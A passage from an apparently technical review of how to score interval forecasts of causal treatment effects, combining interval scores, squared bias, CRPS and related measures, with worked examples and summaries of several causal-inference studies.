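A small bias is easy to miss in the interval score. For normal outcomes, the ideal score is 4φ(h)/α. Expanding the formula around b = 0, where b is the bias in standard deviations of the outcome, shows that a small bias adds (2/α)φ(h)b². The score therefore rises by a proportion of about b²/2 at every nominal level. If enrolment in single villages varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, a bias of 3 points gives b = 0.3. The 95% score rises by less than 5%, from 46.8 to 48.9, while squared bias rises from 0 to 9.

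The same bias worsens the interval score more when the intervals are narrow. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) predicts what would have happened to a unit from what did happen to it, given an assumed correlation ρ between the two outcomes. When ρ was large, errors in the estimated centre led to low coverage and poor interval scores, so the paper recommends a bias-corrected version of its intervals for ρ above 0.5. A larger ρ makes the intervals narrower. If both outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of one after observing the other is √(1 − ρ²), which is 1 for ρ = 0 and 0.44 for ρ = 0.9. A bias of 0.3 raises the score by 5% in the first case and 26% in the second.

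A researcher who knows the bias can find how much it adds to the score by subtracting it from both ends of every interval and scoring again. For the shifted and widened forecast, the score drops from 6.13 to 5.40, so the bias added 0.73. The other 0.72 above the ideal score is due to excess width. For the forecast that is centred but too wide, the whole excess of 1.45 is due to width.

If the forecaster gave no point forecast, the penalties on each side of the interval still give some information about bias. *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) splits the interval score into the width, a penalty for outcomes below the interval and a penalty for outcomes above it. For the shifted and widened forecast, these are 5.30, 0.83 and about 0.001, so nearly all the penalty comes from outcomes below the interval. For the centred forecast, the two penalties are equal.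 The paper calls the penalty for outcomes below the interval an "underprediction penalty", although it applies when the forecast was too high. The split needs many forecasts, as does a count of the misses on each side.

### More data around the wrong value

The formula also applies when the truth is a fixed effect and the forecast varies between samples, because only the distance between them matters. If the forecast has standard deviation s, we divide b and h by s, apply the formula, and multiply the result by s.

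As data accumulate, s shrinks. If the bias doesn't shrink with it, the interval narrows around the wrong value, and every interval eventually misses the true value by nearly |b|. Once the bias is several times s, the 95% interval score is about 40|b| − 74.5s, which approaches 40|b| as s shrinks further, while squared bias stays at b².

In the grant example, the adviser who took the 22-point gap between recipients and other families as the grant's effect had a bias of 18 points. Adding an ordinary 95% interval to that estimate gives the following results.

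| Families in each group | Standard deviation of the forecast | MSE | Expected 95% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.57 | 330.6 | 529 |
| 50,000 | 0.26 | 324.1 | 701 |
| No limit | 0 | 324 | 720 |

More data slightly improves the MSE but makes the interval score a third worse, because the adviser becomes more certain of the wrong number. With a smaller bias, the score improves as s falls until s is about as large as the bias, then gets worse. An interval score that rises with the sample size therefore suggests bias.

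A simulation in *A causal inference framework for spatial confounding* (2021) comes close to this limit. It had a true effect of 1 and 1,000 observations. One method had a bias of 0.077, a standard deviation of 0.016 and 0% interval coverage. A spline-based method had almost no bias, a standard deviation of 0.006 and 96% coverage. If both methods' 95% intervals extended 1.96 standard deviations to each side, the biased method's expected interval score would be about 65 times the other's, although its RMSE was only about 13 times as large.

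### Four ways to combine the measures

Suppose four methods estimate the same fixed effect in percentage points, and each gives a 95% interval equal to its estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its own standard deviation.

| Method | Bias | Standard deviation | Squared bias | MSE | Expected 95% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 14.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 9.6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.5 |
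| D | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.25 | 15.6 |

The simplest approach is to report both measures and leave the choice to the reader. This discards nothing, but it doesn't produce a ranking.

A researcher can shorten the list by dropping any method that another method beats on both measures, which removes D and keeps A, B and C. This rule needs no weights and works in any units, but several methods often remain. The result also changes if the researcher uses MSE in place of squared bias. Only C would then remain, because it has both the lowest MSE and the lowest interval score. A study that reports RMSE with the interval score is therefore not a substitute for one that reports squared bias with it.

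Another option is to set a limit on one measure and rank the methods that meet it on the other. If the ministry accepts a squared bias of up to 0.5, it picks B, which has the better interval score of the two methods within the limit. With a limit of 1 it would pick C, and with a limit of 0.1, A. Gneiting and Raftery cite a well-known goal of the same form, which is to make probabilistic forecasts as concentrated as possible subject to calibration.

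A limit on squared bias makes sense if it comes from the decision, for example from the size of error that would lead the ministry to fund a useless programme. But estimates of squared bias are noisy, so a sharp limit will reject some methods by chance. With 20 repetitions, method A would exceed the limit of 0.5 about 15% of the time, even though it is unbiased.

The last option is a weighted sum, the interval score plus λ times squared bias. C has the lowest sum if λ is below 2.8, B if λ is between 2.8 and 17.5, and A if it is higher. Because λ has units, the same value can pick a different winner when the effects are rescaled. If the researcher records effects as fractions instead of percentage points, the interval score shrinks by a factor of 100 and squared bias by a factor of 10,000. With λ = 10, B wins in percentage points and C wins in fractions.

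Using the absolute bias instead of its square solves the problem of units, as does dividing every forecast and outcome by a fixed scale first. The researcher still has to choose the weight. One reference point is the interval score's own penalty for bias, which is about 2.34b²/s at the 95% level when the bias is small compared with s. A weight of 2.34/s on squared bias would roughly double that penalty.

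Any positive weight counts bias twice. Without its bias, C would have an interval score of 4.7, so 2.9 of its 7.5 is already a penalty for bias. Counting bias twice is reasonable if the decision-maker adds up many forecasts, because independent errors partly cancel in a total and bias doesn't. Suppose the ministry adds up forecasts for 100 villages, each with a bias of 1 point and an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. In the total, the bias is 100 and the standard deviation of the other errors is also 100. But the ministry could instead ask for a forecast and an interval for the total and score those, which would penalize the bias correctly without extra weight.

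### Which combinations reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster reports the two ends of an interval and a mean, and the organiser adds the interval score to the squared error of the mean. The expected interval score depends only on the two ends, and the expected squared error depends only on the mean. The forecaster therefore minimises both by reporting the quantiles and mean they believe, so the sum is proper for these three numbers, whatever positive weights the two scores are given. The organiser must let forecasters report a mean that isn't at the centre of the interval, because the mean of a skewed belief won't be there.

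Some sums that look sensible reward forecasters for understating their uncertainty. R-universe's *Prediction scores*, a guide for users of a statistical package, considers adding the forecaster's stated variance to the squared error as a penalty for uncertainty. If the adviser's belief has a variance of 5.5, an honest report has an expected score of 5.5 + 5.5 = 11, while a report that claims zero variance has an expected score of only 5.5.

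Pooled squared bias isn't proper either, if forecasters learn the results as they go. Let S be the sum of a forecaster's errors so far, and suppose the next forecast will be the last of n. If the forecaster deliberately shifts it by m, and the remaining error has variance σ², the expected pooled squared bias is

[(S + m)² + σ²]/n².

The expected pooled squared bias is lowest when m = −S. A forecaster who erred by +1 on the first of two questions can therefore reduce it by aiming 1 point too low on the second. With a variance of 5.5, this lowers it from 1.63 to 1.38.

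The gain is larger over a long series. After ten questions, an honest forecaster with independent errors can expect a pooled squared bias of 0.55. A forecaster who offsets the running total every time leaves only the last error uncancelled and can expect 0.055, but their MSE nearly doubles, from 5.5 to about 10.5. If the interval score is the only other measure, this forecaster can shade the point forecasts without worsening that score by leaving the intervals honest.

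If forecasters submit all their answers before seeing any results, they can't offset past errors. Reporting honestly is then one of the best strategies, but any set of distortions that cancel out does equally well.

Software in a simulation cannot adjust its later forecasts to cancel earlier errors if each run starts without a record of them. Squared bias is therefore safest for comparing automated methods over repeated data sets. In a contest between people, it is better to rank on the interval score and squared error, and to calculate the bias afterwards as a diagnostic.

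### One score for the whole forecast

A researcher could avoid combining measures by scoring the whole distribution at once. Besides the CRPS, common choices are the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the density at the outcome, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score. For a forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is

(y − m)²/s² + ln s².

scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a software package, notes that this score is proper for any distribution with a finite mean and variance but ignores everything except those two numbers. For normal forecasts it ranks forecasters exactly as the logarithmic score does.

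The table shows these scores for the four forecasts from the start of the section, each treated as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of h/1.96.

| Forecast | 95% interval score | CRPS | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.68 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Centred but too wide | 6.13 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Shifted and widened | 6.13 | 0.81 | 1.70 |
| Shifted | 7.53 | 0.84 | 2.00 |

Of the two forecasts that tie on the interval score, both alternatives give the unbiased one a better score. But different forecasts can tie on any single score. For example, a normal forecast with no bias and a standard deviation of 2.9 would have a CRPS of 0.81, the same as the shifted and widened forecast. A single score is enough to choose a forecaster, but it doesn't show what the forecaster should fix.

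The expected Dawid–Sebastiani score includes squared bias. If the outcome has variance σ² and the forecast has bias b and stated variance s², the expected score is (σ² + b²)/s² + ln s². For a given bias, this is lowest when s² = σ² + b², so a forecaster who can't remove a bias does best by adding its square to the stated variance. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021) uses this score for treatment effects, with the sign reversed, and reports coverage separately.

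The score's drawback is that it rises steeply for confident errors. In the grant example, it would be about 52 with 500 families in each group and about 4,900 with 50,000. A few such cases would dominate any average. By contrast, the CRPS would approach 18, the size of the bias, as the groups grew.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, studied 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts and concluded that the CRPS is "insensitive to location bias". This seems to contradict the table, where a bias of 1 raises the CRPS from 0.56 to 0.84. The finding concerns their own scale-free version of the score. They replace each outcome with v, the probability that the expert gave to lower values, so v is 0.5 when the outcome equals the expert's median. The score is then

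v² − v + 1/3,

which is the same for 0.4 and 0.6. Ten outcomes at 0.4 score exactly as well as five at 0.4 and five at 0.6, although only the first set suggests that the expert aims too high. An expert whose outcomes all fall at 0.5 scores 0.083 on average, better than the 0.167 that a calibrated expert can expect, so this version also fails to penalise needlessly wide distributions.

The ordinary CRPS has a milder form of the same weakness. If forecasts are symmetric, the CRPS, interval score and squared error all penalize an error of +1 as much as an error of −1, so averaging any of them over questions doesn't show whether the errors share a direction. Pooled bias does show this because it combines signed errors across questions, but that also lets a forecaster offset one error with another.

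Nane and Cooke also object to the interval score, for which lower is better. For an outcome that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the central 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95. If an expert labels the single point 0.5 a 40% interval, its expected score is 0.83. But the two scores aren't comparable, because each unit of a miss adds 20 to the score at the 90% level and only 3.3 at the 40% level. At the 40% level, the central interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has an expected score of 0.70, better than the single point's 0.83.

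### Averaging over questions in different units

The interval score is in the units of the outcome, so researchers need another way to summarise results across questions with different units. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which tests forecasting systems on real questions, keeps the weighted interval score in each question's own units, compares systems within each question, and builds its overall rankings from those comparisons. This avoids combining scores in different units, but a ranking doesn't show how much better the winner was.

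Other researchers divide by a scale. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the interval score by the median score in the calibration data, which are the past errors used to set the intervals. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the scale of the outcome in each data set. Lee and colleagues give every numerical question its own floor and scale, and report the excess over the floor. One question in a simulated epidemic had a true value of 1,669, a floor of 52 and a scale of 200.

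A researcher who divides the interval score by a scale should divide squared bias by the square of that scale. For example, if the scale is a standard deviation of 10 points between villages, an interval score of 46.8 becomes 4.68 and a squared bias of 9 becomes 0.09.

A proper score stays proper when divided by a number that forecasters can't influence and that doesn't depend on the outcome. Percentage errors don't meet this condition. *Evolving with Open Worlds* measures point accuracy with a symmetric percentage error, 200|m − y|/(|m| + |y|), where m is the reported mean and y is the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be 1 or 9. Reporting their actual mean of 5 gives an expected error of 95%, but reporting 9 gives only 80%.

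The choice of average can also change which method ranks higher. Danisman and colleagues average scores within each data set and then take the geometric mean across data sets, so that the ratio between two methods doesn't depend on any data set's units. The same proportional improvement then counts equally in every data set. If one method scores 10 and 1 on two data sets and another scores 5 and 3, where lower is better, the second method is better by the ordinary mean (4 against 5.5) and the first is better by the geometric mean (3.2 against 3.9). The ordinary mean is more relevant for a ministry that bears the consequences of errors in the original units.

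### Testing the difference between two forecasters

Some questions are much harder than others, and this variation can hide a real difference between forecasters. In an ice sheet study with 20 experts and 16 questions, Nane and Cooke looked at where each outcome fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variance in these positions, and differences between experts accounted for less than 2%.

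The remedy is to compare forecasters on the same questions and analyse the difference in score on each. R-universe recommends this because two forecasters' scores depend on the same outcomes, and because it is more plausible that the differences are independent than that the scores are. *Graph-regularized synthetic control for spatial panels with post-only treated locations* (2026) does this with 100 simulated data sets. Its 95% interval for the average difference is

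d̄ ± 1.98 × s_d/√100,

where d̄ is the average difference, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and 1.98 comes from the t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom.

Suppose two methods' interval scores each have a standard deviation of 5 across data sets, the correlation between them is 0.9, and their averages differ by 0.6. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.2, so the paired confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would give an interval from −0.8 to 2.0, which includes zero.

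The independent unit is often the data set, not the single forecast. Forecasts from the same simulated data set share the same evidence, so Danisman and colleagues average them within each data set, then calculate the standard error from those averages. They acknowledge that their test for a difference between two methods is conservative because it ignores the correlation between the methods' scores.

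*Who Wins Where?* (2026) shows that the noise in the outcome cancels in a paired difference in squared error, so the expected difference between two models is the difference in squared bias plus the difference in variance. In the earlier table, C's variance is 8 lower than A's and its squared bias is 1 higher, so its MSE is 7 lower. A significant difference in squared error therefore doesn't show which model is less biased. For the interval score, the noise doesn't cancel in the same way because the penalty isn't quadratic.

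Squared bias needs a different test because it isn't defined for a single repetition. A researcher can resample whole repetitions at random, keeping the two methods' errors together, and recalculate both corrected squared biases each time. *Interventional Processes for Causal Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) resamples trials in this way to estimate the uncertainty in its interval scores. For squared bias, resampling is less reliable when both biases are close to zero. A paired test of signed errors wouldn't work, because it would show a clear difference between methods with biases of +1 and −1 even though their squared biases are the same.

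The result also depends on what the researcher resamples. Lee and colleagues calculate one interval by resampling the forecasting models and another by resampling replays of the simulation. They report the two separately and point out that neither includes both sources of uncertainty.

Testing several methods on two measures raises the chance of a false positive, so Danisman and colleagues use Hochberg's correction. They sort the M p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05/(M − k + 1). The comparisons with the k smallest p-values count as significant. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, all three comparisons are significant because the largest p-value is below 0.05. If the largest were 0.06, only the comparison with 0.01 would be significant.

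### Studies that report both

No causal study seems to have reported the interval score and squared bias together under those names. The closest matches come from other fields. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) predicts norovirus concentrations at monitoring sites and reports the MSE, signed bias, coverage and 95% interval score. Squaring the reported bias gives only a pooled figure.

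*Spatially Selected and Dependent Random Effects for Small Area Estimation* (2024), a study of rent burdens in North Carolina, reports MSE, absolute bias, coverage and interval score over 100 simulations. Because it averages absolute biases, positive and negative biases in different areas don't cancel, but this average doesn't determine the average squared bias. For example, biases of 1 and 1 in two areas have the same average absolute bias as biases of 0 and 2, but the average squared bias is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

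*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) estimates how the effects of an exposure build up over time, and splits each method's error into squared bias and variance. In three of its four simulated settings, rival methods' errors grew mainly because of squared bias. The paper reports the coverage and width of intervals, but not an interval score.

Among causal studies, Danisman and colleagues come close to using both measures. They report a standardised 95% interval score and the square root of PEHE, which mixes squared bias with variance. *Interventional Processes for Causal Uncertainty Quantification* reports interval scores and a measure of calibration error. *Modified Causal Forest* (2022) estimates 5,000 individual effects and reports their average absolute bias, the MSE and the coverage of 90% intervals.

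*From Control to Treatment* (2026), which forecasts treatment effects beyond the end of the data, reports bias, RMSE, and the coverage and average length of 90% intervals. Coverage and length don't determine the interval score, but if the errors are roughly normal and the intervals have similar widths, a reader can estimate it from the bias, RMSE and average length, using the formula at the start of the section with 20 in place of 40. For example, if a method has a bias of 1, an RMSE of 1.41 and an average length of 3.29, its errors have a standard deviation of 1 and its expected 90% interval score is about 6.4, compared with 4.1 without the bias.

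## What comparisons of treatment-effect models have found

A treatment-effect model can make good point forecasts and still give poor intervals. The point forecast of a unit's effect depends only on the expected outcomes with and without the treatment. The right interval width also depends on how the unit's two outcomes are related, and no real data set shows that.

Danisman and colleagues studied this problem in causal prior-data fitted networks and reported the root PEHE (the typical error in predicted individual or subgroup effects) and a 95% interval score. Developers train such a network on a very large number of simulated data sets, and the procedure for generating them is called the prior. The network can then return a predictive distribution for a new data set without further training. The causal version predicts outcomes under an intervention.

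Most earlier causal networks learned from only one outcome per simulated unit, although a simulation can easily produce both. Danisman and colleagues retrained three of them on both outcomes together. The benefit comes from the variance of the effect,

Var(Y(1) − Y(0)) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes and ρ is their correlation among units with the same recorded characteristics. If both standard deviations are 10 points, the effect has a standard deviation of 14.1 points when ρ is 0 but only 6.3 when ρ is 0.8. A network that has learned the outcomes separately needs someone to assume a value for ρ, and the default is 0.

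Even the true ρ may give the wrong variance for the effect. In an example from the paper, both outcomes contain the same noise, with variance 1, so the true correlation is 1. The network's predictions also include uncertainty about each expected outcome, with an independent variance of 1 for each. Subtracting one outcome from the other cancels the noise but not this uncertainty, so the correct variance is 2. The table adds the coverage and interval scores that follow if all the distributions are normal.

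| Assumption about the two outcomes | Variance of predicted effect | Coverage of 95% interval | Expected 95% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct joint distribution | 2 | 95% | 6.6 |
| Independent | 4 | 99.4% | 7.9 |
| Correlation of 1, as in the noise | 0 | 0% | 45.1 |

The point forecast is the same in all three rows, so PEHE can't distinguish them.

### Where point error and interval score disagree

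The main tests used three sets of simulated data. RealCause imitates five well-known data sets and draws the two outcomes independently. The second set covers six causal scenarios, such as one with an unobserved confounder, and the correlation between the outcomes is close to 1 wherever it can be calculated. ComplexMech draws a new random causal model each time, and the outcomes are usually strongly correlated. Danisman and colleagues compared each jointly trained network with its original version, for which they assumed a ρ of −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

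For average effects, the jointly trained networks had significantly better interval scores in 42 of 48 comparisons. These covered four networks (one of the three models appears in two versions), three datasets and four values of ρ. Changing ρ alters the width of the original network's interval but not its point forecast, so there are 12 comparisons of point error. For each of the 12, the table shows how joint training changed the point error and at how many of the four values of ρ it improved the interval score.

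| Network | RealCause | Six scenarios | ComplexMech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Better, 4 of 4 | Better, 4 of 4 | Better, 4 of 4 |
| UWYK, without a causal graph | Better, 4 of 4 | Better, 4 of 4 | Better, 4 of 4 |
| UWYK, with a partial causal graph | No clear difference, 0 of 4 | Better, 4 of 4 | Better, 4 of 4 |
| CausalPFN, causal training stage only | No clear difference, 4 of 4 | Worse, 3 of 4 | No clear difference, 3 of 4 |

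Whenever joint training reduced the point error, it also improved every interval score. Point error and interval scores gave different results mainly for CausalPFN. On the six scenarios, joint training made CausalPFN's estimates of the average effect less accurate but improved its interval score at three of the four values of ρ. The 42 successes are not fully independent, because the four comparisons in each cell share one jointly trained network and the same test data.

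For individual effects, joint training can improve root PEHE without clearly improving the interval score, and vice versa. On RealCause, it significantly reduced the root PEHE of two of the four networks. But none of the four had a significantly better interval score than its original version with ρ set to 0, the correct value for RealCause, and two were 14–27% worse. On ComplexMech, joint training left CausalPFN's root PEHE about the same but improved its interval score at every value of ρ.

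Point errors and interval scores ranked the networks differently most sharply when the jointly trained network was compared with the released version of CausalPFN, which had an extra training stage on real data. On the six scenarios, the released version had lower point errors for both individual and average effects. But the jointly trained network had a lower (better) interval score of 1.96, against 2.14 to 3.44 for the released version, depending on ρ.

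CausalPFN has an advantage on point error because it learns from expected outcomes, without the noise in each unit's result. The joint version was also at a disadvantage because its grid was coarser. To keep the amount of computation similar, Danisman and colleagues replaced a grid of 1,024 values for one outcome with a 32-by-32 grid for the pair, which made each step 32 times wider. On the six scenarios, this left joint training with a worse interval score for individual effects than the original trained on the same causal stage. When they retrained the original on an equally coarse grid, joint training scored 6–44% better.

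### What the averages include

Danisman and colleagues average root PEHE across data sets with a geometric mean, which keeps the data sets with the largest numbers, such as earnings in dollars, from dominating the result.

However, the percentage reductions in root PEHE understate the true improvement. On most data sets, the target is the unit's own simulated effect, which includes variation that no model could predict. This variation adds the same amount to every model's expected mean squared error, so it doesn't change their expected ranking, but it shrinks the proportional difference. Suppose two models have mean squared errors of 4 and 1 against the true conditional average effect, and the unpredictable part has a variance of 5. The root errors are 2 and 1 without that part, a 50% reduction, but 3 and 2.45 with it, an 18% reduction.

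The study's protocol also makes it impossible to separate squared bias from variance for a given causal model, because the network learns from only one data set per simulated model.

### Coverage that holds only on familiar data

Danisman and colleagues used a conformal method to set the width of the intervals for average effects. For each network, they drew 500 data sets from its prior and found the factor by which each interval had to be scaled to just reach the true average effect. They applied the 476th smallest of the 500 factors to every new interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage on new data sets from the same prior.

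On held-out data from the priors, coverage was between 94.6% and 95.4% for every network, whether jointly trained or not, and at every assumed ρ. A coverage check on that data could not distinguish the networks, because the method had rescaled each network's intervals until they passed.

The test data don't come from the priors, and Danisman and colleagues point out that the intervals therefore aren't guaranteed to have their stated coverage. The published interval scores show how well the networks transfer to unfamiliar data, which is more useful to someone with real data, since those won't come from the prior either. However, a poor score could mean either that the network learned badly or that its prior didn't resemble the test data.

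### Estimation error in narrow intervals

The correlation ρ can also help predict a unit's outcome under one treatment when its outcome under the other is already on record. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* calls it the cross-world correlation, because it links an outcome in the actual world to one in a world where the unit received the other treatment. Suppose a model predicts 75% enrolment for villages of a certain kind without a cash transfer and 79% with it. A village without the transfer turns out to have 85%, 10 points above its prediction. If ρ is 0.6 and both outcomes vary equally, the method adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 points to the 79% prediction, so its forecast for this village with the transfer is also 85%.

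The observed outcome also reduces the uncertainty. The method multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 − ρ²), so if ρ is 0.6, a half-width of 10 points becomes 8. If ρ is 1, the interval shrinks to a single value.

The two model predictions contain estimation errors, which shift the centre of the interval and don't shrink as the interval narrows. The paper's ordinary intervals therefore cover too little at high values of ρ. Its bias-corrected intervals extend further on each side by ρ² times the half-width of a confidence interval for the centre, obtained by refitting the model to resampled data. If that half-width is 3 points, the corrected interval in the example extends 8 + 0.36 × 3 = 9.1 points to each side. With ρ at 0.95, the uncorrected half-width would be 3.1 points and the corrected one 5.8.

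The paper recommends the correction only for ρ above 0.5, since the ordinary version is much faster and the correction adds little when ρ is small.

The experiments measure mean squared error and a 90% interval score for the counterfactual outcome. The table gives results for the corrected intervals, averaged over 50 repetitions, on simulated data with 1,000 units and one recorded characteristic. In the columns marked "wrong ρ", the method used the true ρ plus a random error of up to 0.5 in either direction, with the sum capped at 1.

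| True ρ | MSE, true ρ | MSE, wrong ρ | Interval score, true ρ | Interval score, wrong ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14 | 2.24 | 5.77 | 5.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.80 | 5.10 | 5.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 4.04 | 5.61 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 1.94 |

Both measures improve as ρ rises, because the observed outcome becomes more informative. Assuming a wrong ρ worsens both by similar percentages, except when the true value is 0.75. In that case, it raises the mean squared error by 13% and the interval score by 39%, probably because the assumed value is often at or near 1, which makes the intervals much too narrow.

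Pooled squared bias would not detect a wrong ρ. If the assumed ρ is too high, the forecasts are too high for villages that did better than predicted and too low for villages that did worse, and these errors cancel on average. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the paper proves that different values of ρ can produce the same observable data.

The measures diverged more on data that combined the recorded characteristics of 747 infants with simulated test scores. With one characteristic and the true ρ supplied, raising ρ from 0.75 to 1 barely changed the mean squared error (6.37 to 6.28) but increased the interval score from 6.95 to 13.10. When the true ρ was 1, supplying the wrong value gave a better interval score (9.48), probably because any error could only make ρ too low and the intervals wider. Results on these data varied a lot between repetitions, so the exact figures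 are uncertain.

The study doesn't use PEHE, because a model with a perfect PEHE can still predict counterfactual outcomes badly. A common way to predict them is to add the estimated average effect for similar units to the observed outcome. If both outcomes have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the mean squared error of this method is 2(1 − ρ)σ² even when the estimated average effect is exact. Ignoring the observed outcome gives an error of σ², and weighting it correctly gives (1 − ρ²)σ². With ρ at 0.25, these errors are 1.5σ², σ² and 0.94σ², so adding the effect to the observed outcome does worst despite having a PEHE of zero.

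### Outcomes with only two values

The interval score can also give good and bad forecasts the same score. Both studies used records of nearly 12,000 pairs of low-weight twins and treated whether one twin survived to age one as the other's counterfactual outcome. If death counts as 1 and survival as 0, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1 whenever each outcome has a probability above 2.5%. A forecast of a 3% chance of death therefore gets the same score as a forecast of a 70% chance.

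For this reason, Danisman and colleagues report only mean squared error on the twins. Joint training reduced it by 22–48% compared with the original networks, averaged over the values of ρ that the data allow. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* reports 90% interval scores for its corrected intervals on the twins of 1.06, 2.24 and 0.97 with 1, 10 and 71 recorded characteristics. Giving the interval from 0 to 1 for every child would score exactly 1, so these figures are little evidence of skill. When the outcome has only two values, it is better to score the probability of death.

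### Calibration error beside the interval score

*Interventional Processes for Causal Uncertainty Quantification* estimates how the average outcome changes with the level of a treatment, such as a dose. It reports RMSE, the 95% interval score and a calibration error. The calibration error is the absolute gap between coverage and nominal level, averaged over treatment levels and a range of nominal levels, so overcoverage at one treatment level can't cancel undercoverage at another. For example, if 95% intervals cover 99% of the time at half the doses and 91% at the rest, overall coverage is 95%, but the calibration error at that nominal level is 4 percentage points.

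The paper adds the interval score because calibration alone doesn't penalise unnecessarily wide intervals. Its formula has 2/(1 − α) where the usual one has 2/α, because it uses α for the nominal coverage level. At the 95% level, both formulas give a penalty of 40 for each unit by which the true value falls outside the interval. A reader who put 0.95 into the usual formula would get a penalty of 2.1, and forecasters scored that way would do best by reporting 5% intervals.

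One test used an established benchmark with hidden common causes and 100 observations per data set. The table gives averages over 50 simulated data sets.

| Method | RMSE | Calibration error | 95% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's method | 0.36 | 0.05 | 2.27 |
| BayesIMP | 0.38 | 0.11 | 2.99 |
| Sampling from Gaussian processes | 0.40 | 0.19 | 6.67 |
| Doubly robust regression | 0.61 | 0.13 | 8.37 |
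| Orthogonal random forest | 0.84 | 0.16 | 10.34 |

RMSE and the interval score rank the methods identically, but calibration error ranks the sampling method last instead of third. The sampling method's RMSE is only 5% higher than BayesIMP's, but its interval score is more than twice as high. The lead of the paper's method is less certain, because resampling the trials gives a standard deviation of 2.03 for its interval score and 2.38 for BayesIMP's.

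The rankings differ more in a simpler simulation where most observed treatment levels lie near one end of the range. The table shows the paper's method with and without its step that adjusts the intervals to improve calibration.

| Method | RMSE | Calibration error | 90% interval score | 95% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from Gaussian processes | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.74 |
| The paper's method, unadjusted | 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.87 | 2.61 |
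| The paper's method, adjusted | 0.36 | 0.06 | 1.43 | 1.70 |
| BayesIMP | 0.45 | 0.19 | 2.92 | 4.47 |

The unadjusted method has lower calibration error than the sampling method, but its 95% interval score is 50% worse and its RMSE is higher. The paper's claim that its adjusted method has the best interval scores in this setting holds only at the 95% level. At the 90% level, the sampling method is slightly better. Both differences between the adjusted and sampling methods are smaller than the standard deviations of the scores, so the two are effectively tied on intervals.

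### Conclusions that a joint score could change

Causal researchers were already reporting several measures side by side before any of these studies. Dorie and colleagues described a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference that compared methods on bias, RMSE, and the coverage and length of their intervals. Each measure covers a gap left by another, but unlike the interval score, a list of separate measures doesn't set how much extra length is acceptable for a given gain in coverage.

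*Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* instead uses a score based on the forecast's mean and variance. It simulates a large trial modelled on a real one, in which American ninth-graders learned to think of intelligence as something they can develop. The real trial sampled about 70 of some 12,000 schools. The paper's method estimates outcomes for many small groups of students, using data from the other groups to inform each estimate, then weights the groups by their share of the population. For groups as small as 1.3% of the population, the method had lower bias and variance than standard methods.

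Lower bias and variance guarantee a lower mean squared error, but not better intervals. Suppose one method has no bias and a standard deviation of 1, but reports a standard deviation of 0.5. Another has no bias and a standard deviation of 1.3, which it reports correctly. The first has the lower mean squared error, 1 against 1.69, but a worse expected 95% interval score, 8.9 against 6.1. The second method also does better on the score based on mean and variance, 1.5 against 2.6.

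Conclusions are most open to revision in studies that report coverage without any measure of interval width, such as *Modified Causal Forest*. If two methods in such a study had similar errors and coverage, the reader couldn't tell whether one had produced much wider intervals.

Reporting average width helps, but the ranking of methods may still depend on how far outcomes fall outside the intervals. In Delbianco and Tohmé's simulation of 90% intervals, the version of Lei and Candès's method with shorter intervals had 87% coverage and an average width of 11.3. The version that makes the same adjustment for every unit had 98% coverage and an average width of 18.6. For a 90% interval, the score adds 20 times the distance by which an outcome misses, so the shorter intervals would score better unless their misses averaged more than about 2.8. If the errors were roughly normal, the misses would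 average about 1.6.

In that case the wide intervals have better coverage, but the narrow ones might well have a better interval score. However, the narrow intervals covered only 58% of effects in their worst subgroup, so someone responsible for that subgroup could reasonably reject them whatever their average score. Other conclusions hold under any of these measures. In the spatial confounding simulation, for example, one method was worse on bias, standard deviation and coverage.

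## Scoring forecasts against simulated worlds and real experiments

Researchers who simulate data can generate both outcomes for every unit. Nobody can do this for a real situation, so there is no direct way to check an analyst's prediction of what a different decision would have led to. Analysts make such predictions when they review an intelligence failure and conclude that other methods would have prevented it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on these forecasts called FOCUS, which had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations instead.

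*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, describes an IARPA-funded counterfactual forecasting task. Participants learned one of five simulations, including the games Stratego and Hanabi, and worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered 18 questions, six on each of three counterfactual scenarios. Members named the most likely outcome and assigned probabilities to a set of answer bins.

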